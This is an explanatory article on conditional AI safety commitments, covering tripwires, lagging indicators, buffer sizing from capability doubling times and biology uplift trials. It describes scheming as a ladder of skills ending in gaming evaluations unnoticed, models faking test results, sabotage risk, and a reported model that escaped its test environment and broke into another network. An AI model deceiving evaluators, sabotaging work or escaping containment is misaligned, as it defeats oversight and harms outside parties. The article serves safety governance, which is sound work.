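# Lagging indicators as tripwires in conditional AI safety commitments

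## What a conditional safety commitment is, and what makes an indicator lag

A conditional safety commitment, often called an if-then commitment, is a promise or rule that a stated safeguard must be in place if a stated condition holds. Companies that build the most capable AI models began publishing such commitments in September 2023, usually in the form "if a model can do X, then we will have Y ready". Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built rules around them. Part of their appeal is that people who disagree about when, or whether, AI models will become dangerous can agree to the same commitment, since it requires safeguards only if such models arrive and little more than testing until then.

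A conditional safety commitment depends on someone measuring whether its condition holds. If that measurement changes only after people have been harmed, the safeguard comes too late for them.

### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, illustrated conditional commitments with a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. The novice has a college education but no relevant expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The commitment takes effect if the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting the advice. It must also secure the model's weights, the numbers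 that make up the trained model, so that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even store the model.

In 2024 this was a thought experiment, and Karnofsky judged that even the best models were not close to the line. That judgement is now out of date. During 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts. In the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, the company undertakes to maintain or improve its existing protections against this kind of misuse. Karnofsky was not a neutral observer, since he had helped to develop the idea in 2023 and, as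 he disclosed, is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial stake, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The *tripwire* is the condition that triggers the response, which in the example is the ability to coach the novice. The *safeguard* is what the commitment requires in response, here the misuse protections and secured model weights. The *trigger metric* is the measurement people use to decide whether a model has crossed the tripwire, and it almost never measures the tripwire condition itself.

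Karnofsky's ideal experiment would give basic equipment to two groups of determined novices, give the model to one group and keep the other as a control, tell both to produce and release a weapon, and count the successes. Researchers call a comparison of people working with and without a model's help an uplift trial. Nobody can run this one, because success would mean a real weapon. Testers can instead set laboratory tasks that are about as hard as the real steps but use a harmless organism, or have a human expert play the part of a future model to learn where advice matters most. When Karnofsky wrote, they most often just asked the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to be much help in making a weapon, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it would help. This is one reason commitments can include a buffer, a margin that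 sets the trigger below the dangerous level.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee who serves as Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They then share their decision with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both bodies must approve the assessment when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks. Ordinarily, then, the people who read the trigger metric also run the business that the safeguard would slow down.

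A commitment needs a condition only where the safeguard is expensive. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, made this one of his criteria for choosing tripwires: if a quick, cheap measure would deal with a risk, developers can take it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible. He reserved tripwires for threats with damage to match the cost, meaning a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. His candidates were:

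- advice to novices on chemical and biological weapons
- help for state programmes developing such weapons
- much cheaper professional persuasion
- help for state cyber programmes
- rapid discovery or exploitation of software vulnerabilities
- the automation of AI research itself

The cost criterion is also why timing matters so much, because the safeguards that deserve a tripwire, such as security good enough to stop skilled thieves from stealing the model weights, take time to build.

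### Where such commitments stand in late 2026

Most of the existing frameworks trace back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to monitor how close their models came to them. In the extreme case they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. Four more companies had joined by December 2025, and twelve had published a policy, by the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

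Three of those policies come up most often. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" level, and at "Critical" OpenAI must halt further development until its safeguards meet the standard for that level. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early warning tests with their own alert thresholds. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The companies' thresholds differ even where their models are similar.

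The law has mostly followed company practice. California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting, and New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, is similar. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the binding duties of the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The two laws and the code push developers to write down their tripwires but largely let them choose what those tripwires are.

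The force of the result is doubtful. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks than before, but found that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. Bengio and colleagues add that no standardised external audits check whether companies keep to their frameworks. Pressure for something firmer now comes partly from inside the industry. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, along with speed limits on AI that improves itself. At the end of November, Anthropic, which Amodei runs, had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026,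 *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### Leading and lagging

A *leading indicator* moves before the event it is meant to warn of, and a *lagging indicator* moves only after it. Both terms come from economics. In the November 2026 prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic stated that it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and wrote that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) highlights this phrase and explains that a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is over.

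Which indicators lag others depends on the order of the steps by which a model comes to hurt someone. A developer uses chips, data and money to train a model, which then has some capability. People get access to it, some of them try to misuse it, some of those succeed, and eventually somebody reports the harm. Something can be measured at each step.

| Step | Common trigger metrics | Moves before | Moves after |
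|---|---|---|---|
| Training resources | Computing power used in training | The finished model | The decision to train |
| Capability | Benchmarks, expert probing, uplift trials, pace of progress across models | Misuse by the public, if testing precedes release | The arrival of the capability |
| Access | Number of users, publication of weights | Most attempts at misuse | Release |
| Attempted misuse | Blocked accounts, flagged requests | Successful attacks | The first attempts |
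| Harm | Deaths, financial losses, broken systems | Later harms of the same kind | The first victims |
| Reported harm | Notices to regulators, entries in incident databases | Later harms, if someone acts on the report | The harm itself, plus the time to notice, trace and file it |

Training compute, in the top row, is appealing because a developer knows roughly how much a run will use before it starts, but it is becoming a less reliable indicator of danger. Developers can now improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and Bengio and colleagues point out that a threshold on training compute may miss this.

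Indicators further down record what people have actually done. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). A blocked account is an early warning of an attack but a late warning that the public has access to a model worth misusing, since the account holder was already using it. A count of blocked accounts also leaves out any attempts the company didn't notice.

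An indicator leads or lags a particular event, so calling a metric "lagging" means little unless the event is named. Suppose a model finishes training in March, a test in June shows that it can help a novice cause harm, and the first person able to exploit this would get access in September. The test lags the capability by three months, but it still comes three months before the harm. This second interval, between the trigger and the harm, is the *lead time*. The developer has to put safeguards in place within it, and each week of delay in testing shortens it by a week.

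Something close to this may already have happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that reading, so the crossing is not an established fact. If it did happen, the public finding came almost four months later, though still before any catastrophe.

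The event that matters also depends on the threat. For misuse by the public, danger begins at release, so a test in the final weeks before release can still be a leading indicator. The same test lags the danger of theft, which begins when training ends and there are finished weights to copy. It also lags the danger that an AI system might sabotage the work of the company that built it, which begins when staff start to rely on the system, possibly long before any customer sees it. Anthropic's policy does cover models in internal use. The company must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than models it has already analysed. However, the 30 days start at that determination rather than at first use.

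### Why choose a late indicator

Designers still have decent reasons to choose a later indicator over the earliest signal available. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Late indicators provide firmer evidence. A documented attack with a model's transcripts attached is hard to dispute, whereas a high score on a biology test may mean only that the model memorised similar questions in training.

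False alarms also do harm. A company that holds back a harmless model loses customers to a less cautious rival, and the public loses whatever good the model would have done. Restricting a model is also politically easier after an attack, when a regulator can point to the victims, than on the basis of a test score, which the regulator has to defend to people with money at stake. The validity of many benchmarks is hard to judge even for specialists.

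Early evidence can be hard to interpret. In a February note on its policy, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated AI research. It conceded that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore decided to stop relying on that judgement alone and to write a report on sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.5. The November determination relied on forecasts, which are an even earlier kind of evidence. Using forecasts allows more time to respond, but Anthropic has kept some of them confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the trigger fired for good reason.

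For some harms, a late indicator is the right choice. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud, where early incidents would probably push banks to invest in better detection before the losses grew very large. He thought that risks which build up through many smaller incidents may be better handled by noticing and reacting than by commitments made in advance. That works because society can survive the first cases and learn from them. With a weapon that could start a pandemic, the first reported harm may be the catastrophe, so the designer of a commitment has to use the less conclusive evidence that comes before it.

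## How early a trigger has to fire

A trigger is early enough if the safeguard it sets off is working before the danger arrives. A designer can find the right trigger level by starting from the danger and working back through everything that has to happen before it arrives.

Suppose a model passes the trigger level the day after a test. Nobody notices until the next test, which is *I* months away. Running that test and deciding what to do takes another *E* months, and installing the safeguards takes *M* months more. The developer's models keep improving all this time. If the relevant capability doubles every *D* months, then by the time the safeguards work it has grown by a factor of

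2^((I + E + M) / D)

and the trigger has to sit below the dangerous level by at least that factor.

Suppose a developer tests every three months, needs one month to test and decide and six months to install safeguards, and capability doubles every four months. In the worst case, the delays add up to ten months, or two and a half doublings, so capability grows by a factor of about 5.7 before the safeguards are in place. If the danger starts when models can do tasks that take a human expert 40 hours, the trigger should be set at about 7 hours. A trigger at 20 hours is only one doubling, or four months, before the danger, so the safeguards could arrive six months late.

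If the same developer builds its safeguards in advance, *M* is zero, the delays shrink to four months, and the factor falls to 2. A trigger at 20 hours is then early enough.

### Putting in a published doubling time

Most test scores cannot keep doubling, because a model that gets 60 percent of the questions right cannot get twice as many. Researchers instead use the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long a human expert needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how hard the work is, not how long the model can run by itself.

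The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks a time horizon for hacking tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this horizon, measured at an 80 percent success rate, has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The institute's November 2025 estimate was 8 months. For software tasks, METR (2026) reported a doubling time of around 7 months from 2019 to 2025, while AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's results since late 2024. With the delays from the example, these doubling times give quite different buffers.

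| Doubling time | Basis | Factor if safeguards take 6 months | Factor if safeguards are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 estimate | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 7 months | METR, software tasks, 2019–2025 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 4.7 months | AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 estimate | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| 4.2 months | AISI from METR's data, software tasks since late 2024 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 months | Illustrative | 32 | 4 |

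A designer who trusted the estimate of an eight-month doubling time in November 2025 would have set the trigger a factor of 2.4 below the dangerous level. At the pace AISI estimated three months later, that buffer would last less than six months, while the full response takes ten.

Even 4.7 months is probably too slow by now. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested later, beat the trend substantially, and the institute could not tell whether they marked a new trend. Progress also comes in jumps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off for the test. A developer that assumes smooth progress could find that one model is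 well below the trigger and a later one is already past the dangerous level of capability.

The 4.7-month figure covers fairly narrow skills, such as reverse engineering and exploiting websites, in self-contained exercises. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per task because, without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. These measurements don't provide a doubling time for biology, so the designer of a bioweapons trigger cannot apply the figure directly.

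How early a trigger has to fire also depends on the range of the test. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If danger began at 100 hours, a 4.4-fold buffer would put the trigger at about 23 hours, which neither suite could measure well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still described the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). This favours a generous buffer, since a lower trigger is easier to test for.

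Reanalyses of METR's data suggest that the doubling time is more robust than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis handles uncertainty about human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. The time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times were systematically wrong. At a four-month doubling time, an error of that size would change the warning time by almost five months.

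Equal proportional increases in time horizon can also differ in difficulty. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trigger at 5 minutes for a danger at 30 would leave a sixfold buffer, but models might cross it quickly.

Benchmark trends may also make the danger look closer than it is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If the true doubling time were eight months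 instead of four, the developer would need less than half the factor of 5.7. But this evidence concerns research work, where a company wants reliable results, whereas an attacker who can try repeatedly does not need to succeed 80 percent of the time.

Doubling times can also shrink. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that progress on an internal capability index was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. If a similar speed-up halved a four-month doubling time, a buffer of 5.7 would last five months instead of ten, and the developer would need a buffer of 32 to cover the same ten months. The developer would also need time to notice the change.

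### Ways to gain lead time

A bigger buffer is the simplest way to gain lead time, but the developer can also shorten the delays. Testing every month instead of every three months lowers the factor in the example from 5.7 to 4. Calendar intervals work badly when models improve unevenly. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models trail the most advanced ones, therefore calls for a new round of full tests whenever a model uses at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one tested. It also requires a round at least every six months, to catch improvements that developers make after the main training run.

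Such improvements can be large. AISI had already reported on Claude Mythos Preview when it received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model. That checkpoint completed a cyber range that no model had completed before. A company that tests each named model only once would miss such a change.

There is less to gain from *E*. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs in a time-horizon evaluation could in theory finish in a day, but in practice the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the model cheated. One month for testing and a decision is therefore reasonable for automated tests, but much too short for laboratory trials in biology.

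In the example, installing safeguards accounts for more of the delay than everything else combined. Karnofsky suggested that companies use their commitments as roadmaps, predicting when a model will reach the tripwire and staffing their security and misuse teams to be ready by then. Painter, METR's policy director, advises companies on such policies and reported in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025) that this happens to some extent. Painter had seen the policies motivate security and safety hiring that would not otherwise have happened.

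A company that has not prepared safeguards can still pause development when the trigger fires. Its capabilities then grow only during *I* and *E*, so a factor of 2 is enough, as it would be if the safeguards were ready. But the pause could last up to six months, while competitors continue development. METR's template includes this kind of pause. If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks of starting its full tests that its security matches the model's capabilities, it halts frontier development until it can.

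Early-warning tests let developers watch for danger without putting full safeguards in place each time. Under the template, a developer starts with cheap public benchmarks and begins more thorough testing if a model reaches the set score on any of them. For each hazard, the developer also publishes two sets of scores. The first marks the level below which it is confident that the model lacks the dangerous capability, and the second is its best estimate of how a model with that capability would score. The gap between them is the buffer, stated in numbers that outsiders can check.

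The template also puts a trigger before training. Before scaling up a leading model, the developer writes a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the next model will not cross a threshold for which safeguards are missing. A third party has to approve it. The argument relies on forecasts from scaling laws, fitted curves that relate performance to computing power. In the example, a correct forecast six months ahead would help as much as having the safeguards ready.

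But forecasts are often wrong, and recently they have been too low. On 14 January 2026, when the best model on METR's tests had a 50 percent time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, seven weeks later, METR's estimate for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) cautioned against taking that estimate literally, because its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but judged the forecast "much too conservative". Forecasts are still a good reason to start building safeguards sooner, but errors like this make them a poor reason to test less.

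### Triggers on precursory capabilities

A developer can also watch for an easier skill that has to come before the dangerous one. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, call these precursory capabilities and propose sorting them into zones. Both worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Their proposal borrows from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold, and it works as follows:

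1. Name a red line, a capability whose risk is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.
2. List the skills without which that capability is impossible. To rob a vault, a thief has to pick the lock, which takes skill with tools, which takes good hand-eye coordination.
3. Link each skill to those it depends on and arrange them in zones from basic to dangerous.
4. Test for these skills during development and report each one to a government AI safety institute when it first appears, before release.
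5. Protect the information more strictly as the skills get closer to the red line, and have institutes in different countries alert each other.

The worked example is *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the lightest zone, the system can reason about itself and achieve goals. Next, it can reason that others have power over it and that it could pursue its goals covertly, and then that it would need to undermine their oversight. After that, it can achieve goals covertly and lie about what it can do, first under weak oversight and then under strong oversight. At the red line, it can game evaluations without anyone noticing.

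Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) extends the idea from reporting to the commitments themselves by using precursory capabilities as finer-grained tripwires in company policies. A company could then attach a modest response to an early zone and a more demanding one to a late zone, so much less would depend on a single threshold.

If a skill is necessary for a dangerous capability, a model that lacks the skill cannot have the capability. But the list of necessary skills can be wrong, because a model might reach a dangerous result by a route that is not on the chart. The lightest zones are not much use as triggers because current models already have those skills. Tests for the darkest zones are unreliable because a model that can fake its results could pass them. The middle zones are the most promising, but the order of the skills does not show how many months separate them,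 so a designer still needs a measured rate of progress to estimate how much lead time a zone gives.

### What it costs to fire early

Making a trigger more sensitive also makes it fire more often when nothing is wrong. Some frontier developers have fewer than 30 employees, and Painter recounted one person's warning that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean halting research and moving the whole team of 30 onto security. A company of that size could lose its place at the frontier because of a false alarm.

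False alarms also erode support for a commitment among people who think dangerous AI is far off. If the trigger is set 5.7 times below the dangerous level, they have to pay for safeguards well before anyone can prove them wrong. After a few false alarms, they have good reason to ask for a looser rule.

The pressure to loosen the rule is greatest when the trigger fires before the safeguards are ready. Painter described an escape clause in early proposals for these policies. A developer could continue if it believed that the risk from AI was already intolerably high and that stopping would make things worse, as long as it told the authorities and argued for state intervention. Painter thought part of the pressure to use this clause came from companies expecting to reach dangerous capabilities before their safeguards were available. Preparing safeguards early relieves that pressure and makes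 a false alarm less disruptive, so it should usually come before lowering the trigger.

How low to set the trigger depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A miss means a dangerous model exists before its safeguards work, and a false alarm means the developer pays for safeguards it did not need. The table gives invented outcomes for 100 similar development programmes, with losses measured in multiples of the cost of one false alarm. The lowest total in each column is in bold.

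| Trigger, as a share of the estimated dangerous level | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | Total cost if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 30 | 5 | **35** | 155 | 1,505 |
| One fifth | 10 | 30 | 40 | **80** | 530 |
| One twentieth | 2 | 75 | 77 | 85 | **175** |

Lowering the trigger from one fifth to one twentieth prevents 8 misses and adds 45 false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

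A miss leads to catastrophe only if somebody exploits it or something goes wrong. Suppose one miss in 20 leads to a catastrophe costing $100 billion, so that the average miss costs $5 billion, and a false alarm costs $1 billion. The ratio of the two costs is then 5, and the middle trigger is best. If the catastrophe costs $1 trillion, the ratio is 50, and the earliest trigger is best by a wide margin, even with its 75 false alarms.

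The ratio differs for the company and the public because the company pays for the whole false alarm, while most of the damage from a catastrophe falls on other people. If the company would bear a tenth of the $100 billion in damage, its own ratio is 0.5, and the latest trigger in the table is the cheapest for it. A company that fully accepts its safety team's assessment of the danger can therefore still set the trigger too late for everyone else.

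### Testing before internal use and before release

The calculation needs a deadline, and METR's template sets several for a single model, depending on the hazard. Security against theft must be in place before the developer creates a model that reaches the threshold. Safeguards that keep the model from helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon must work before outside customers get access. For a model that can automate AI research, the main deadline is the start of internal use. By then the developer must have published a plan for keeping safety methods in step with capabilities, along with a safety case that the model will not, for example, sabotage safety research.

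Suppose a developer finishes training a model at the start of January, lets its staff use it from February and releases it in May. The developer starts testing when training ends, takes a month to reach a decision and needs two more months to install safeguards, so the safeguards are working by the start of April. The trigger fired early enough to protect the public release, but staff have already used the model for two months without safeguards. To protect internal use as well, the developer would have to start testing an unfinished checkpoint two months before training ends, and the trigger would need a buffer for any capabilities the model gains in the rest of training.

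A model can cause harm even before internal use begins. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) recounts that in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. A trigger tied to release could not have prevented that. Tests need safeguards too, and the developer has to choose those safeguards based on forecasts and earlier checkpoints.

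Outsiders usually learn of a model's capabilities later than the company does. Pistillo and Stix note that OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card, the document that reports the safety tests, in August. People who defend computer networks need to be ready before attackers get an equally capable model that its developer cannot restrict. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. With a gap of four to seven months, defenders who hear of a dangerous capability only at release and need ten months to respond, as in the example, will be three to six months too late.

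## Using tests of dangerous capabilities as triggers

A well-placed trigger is useful only if the developer can tell when a model has reached it. For misuse, developers rely mostly on *rule-out tests*. A rule-out test is easier than the dangerous task itself, so a model that fails the test should be incapable of the task.

Failing a test is enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but passing one does not prove that the model has it. A pass only creates the need for a harder test. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes an imaginary chief executive whose models keep passing harder tests. On biology questions designed to defeat a web search, the models did as well as PhD students who had an hour per question and could look anything up. A sceptic can reply that recalling facts is not a laboratory skill. On another test, which asked why a laboratory procedure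 had gone wrong, the models did much worse than PhD researchers, so the executive could release them. If next year's model passes that test too, the sceptic can still object that a novice would not know what to ask.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model is dangerous, and a dangerous model would pass the test 99 percent of the time. How much the developer learns depends on how often harmless models also pass.

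| Share of harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 80% | 0.6% | 12% |
| 99% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, a fail is still very reassuring, but a pass barely changes the estimate. In the last row, the test is *saturated*, meaning that almost every model passes and the developer learns nothing from the result.

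A commitment should specify whether safeguards begin when tests show that a model is dangerous or when the developer can no longer show that it is safe. The choice matters once rule-out tests are saturated, because the same scores will never trigger safeguards under the first rule but will trigger them at once under the second, for that model and every stronger one afterwards.

### What the biology tests found

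By February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models "pass most tests we can run quickly and easily" in biology. It described a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports scores on a virology test that includes images. Human experts averaged 0.22, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.48 and Mythos Preview scored 0.57. Anthropic had already dropped the biology tests that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had saturated.

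Even the tests that models still failed had stopped being reassuring. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology planning task, just below the 0.80 that the company considers notable and below its predecessor's 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers, which skipped small steps that earn marks, and did not think the model had become less capable. In another test, models try to design DNA that would get past DNA synthesis companies' screening. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, gives a score of one pathogen out of ten, when even the "low concern" level requires all ten. But Anthropic plans to retire that test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work. Anthropic is probably right about both tests, but a failed test cannot rule out a dangerous capability if the developer does not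 trust the result.

The same DNA test shows why the level should be fixed in advance. In the April and June system cards, a model reached "high concern" if it evaded every screening method for at least one pathogen. In September, it had to meet every criterion for all ten pathogens on every method, which is far harder.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous biological capability is harder to observe and measure than cyber capability. A cyber tester can let a model attack a simulated network from beginning to end, while a biology tester has to rely on an uplift trial that uses a harmless substitute.

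### The wet-lab trial

Anthropic supported "an extensive wet-lab trial", run in a working biology laboratory, and found the results ambiguous. It does not name the trial, but the description fits the one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI. Participants received safety training but no teaching in laboratory technique, and they had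 to work out for themselves which materials to use.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Too few people succeeded to show whether AI helped or hindered them. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

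Other results suggested that AI helped somewhat. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In that group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

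Karnofsky's example of a tripwire was a better than 10 percent chance that a novice succeeds. The trial is only roughly comparable to his scenario, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which made it easier in some ways. Even without that difference, four successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 13 percent, so the largest trial of its kind could not have shown whether the models had passed the 10 percent threshold.

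The results also came out late, in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models before the eight weeks were over. If the relevant capability doubled every four months, as in the earlier example, it would have grown nearly fourfold in those eight months. Anthropic also complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

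Trials on a computer are faster than laboratory trials, but their results can be very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. A trigger based on that trial would probably have fired, while one based on completed laboratory work would not. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices struggle to recognise wrong answers or to ask the right follow-up questions. Participants in both of their groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because much laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

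A designer who uses a laboratory trial as a trigger should therefore measure how far participants get, as well as how many finish, because partial progress is easier to detect and comes earlier.

### Smaller trials before release

Anthropic's 2026 system cards report trials that fit into the weeks before a release. They replace laboratory work with written plans.

| Exercise | Who took part | Result |
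|---|---|---|
| Writing a procedure for making a virus, April | 12 PhD-level biologists with Mythos Preview, 10 with Opus 4.6, 6 with internet only; 16 hours each | Average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, out of a possible 18 |
| Planning a biological catastrophe, April | 10 PhD-level biologists with Mythos Preview; up to 16 hours each | No plan was both much improved by the model and likely to work |
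| Planning a biological catastrophe, June | 5 three-person teams with Mythos 5 | Moderate to high help on most steps, but critical gaps in every plan |
| Protecting a crop from an engineered disease, June | 6 biologists, each paired with an AI expert and using Mythos 5; 16 hours | Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| The same crop exercise, September | 5 biologists, each paired with an AI expert and using Mythos 5.1; 16 hours | Specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the groups apart |

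In the first exercise, Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical errors notable. Mythos Preview's average was well above that, though clearly better than the previous model's. Critical errors are a good trigger metric because they show how close a plan is to working, not only whether it works.

The crop exercise in June was Anthropic's strongest single sign of danger. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Generalists took the top two places, but with only six teams this is weak evidence that they did better than specialists, since it would happen one time in five if the two groups were equally good. Equal performance would still be worrying, because it would mean that the model makes up for missing expertise. Every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure how large the gap between specialists and generalists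 would have been without it.

### Precautionary activation

Companies had to decide what to do before any of these trials had results. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections, which include filters against weapons-related requests and tighter security for the model weights. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that the company was not sure the model had crossed the relevant threshold. OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology that July, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. "High" roughly means that a model can substantially help novices, and *AI and biological risk* treats this level as equivalent to the threshold Anthropic used for Opus 4.

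*Precautionary activation* means applying safeguards because nobody can rule out that a model has reached a threshold. This has become routine at Anthropic. The company's lower threshold, now called CB-1, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic still finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether its models have this ability, so it treats them as if they do. It wrote of Mythos 5 that it would need "compelling evidence to the contrary" to do otherwise.

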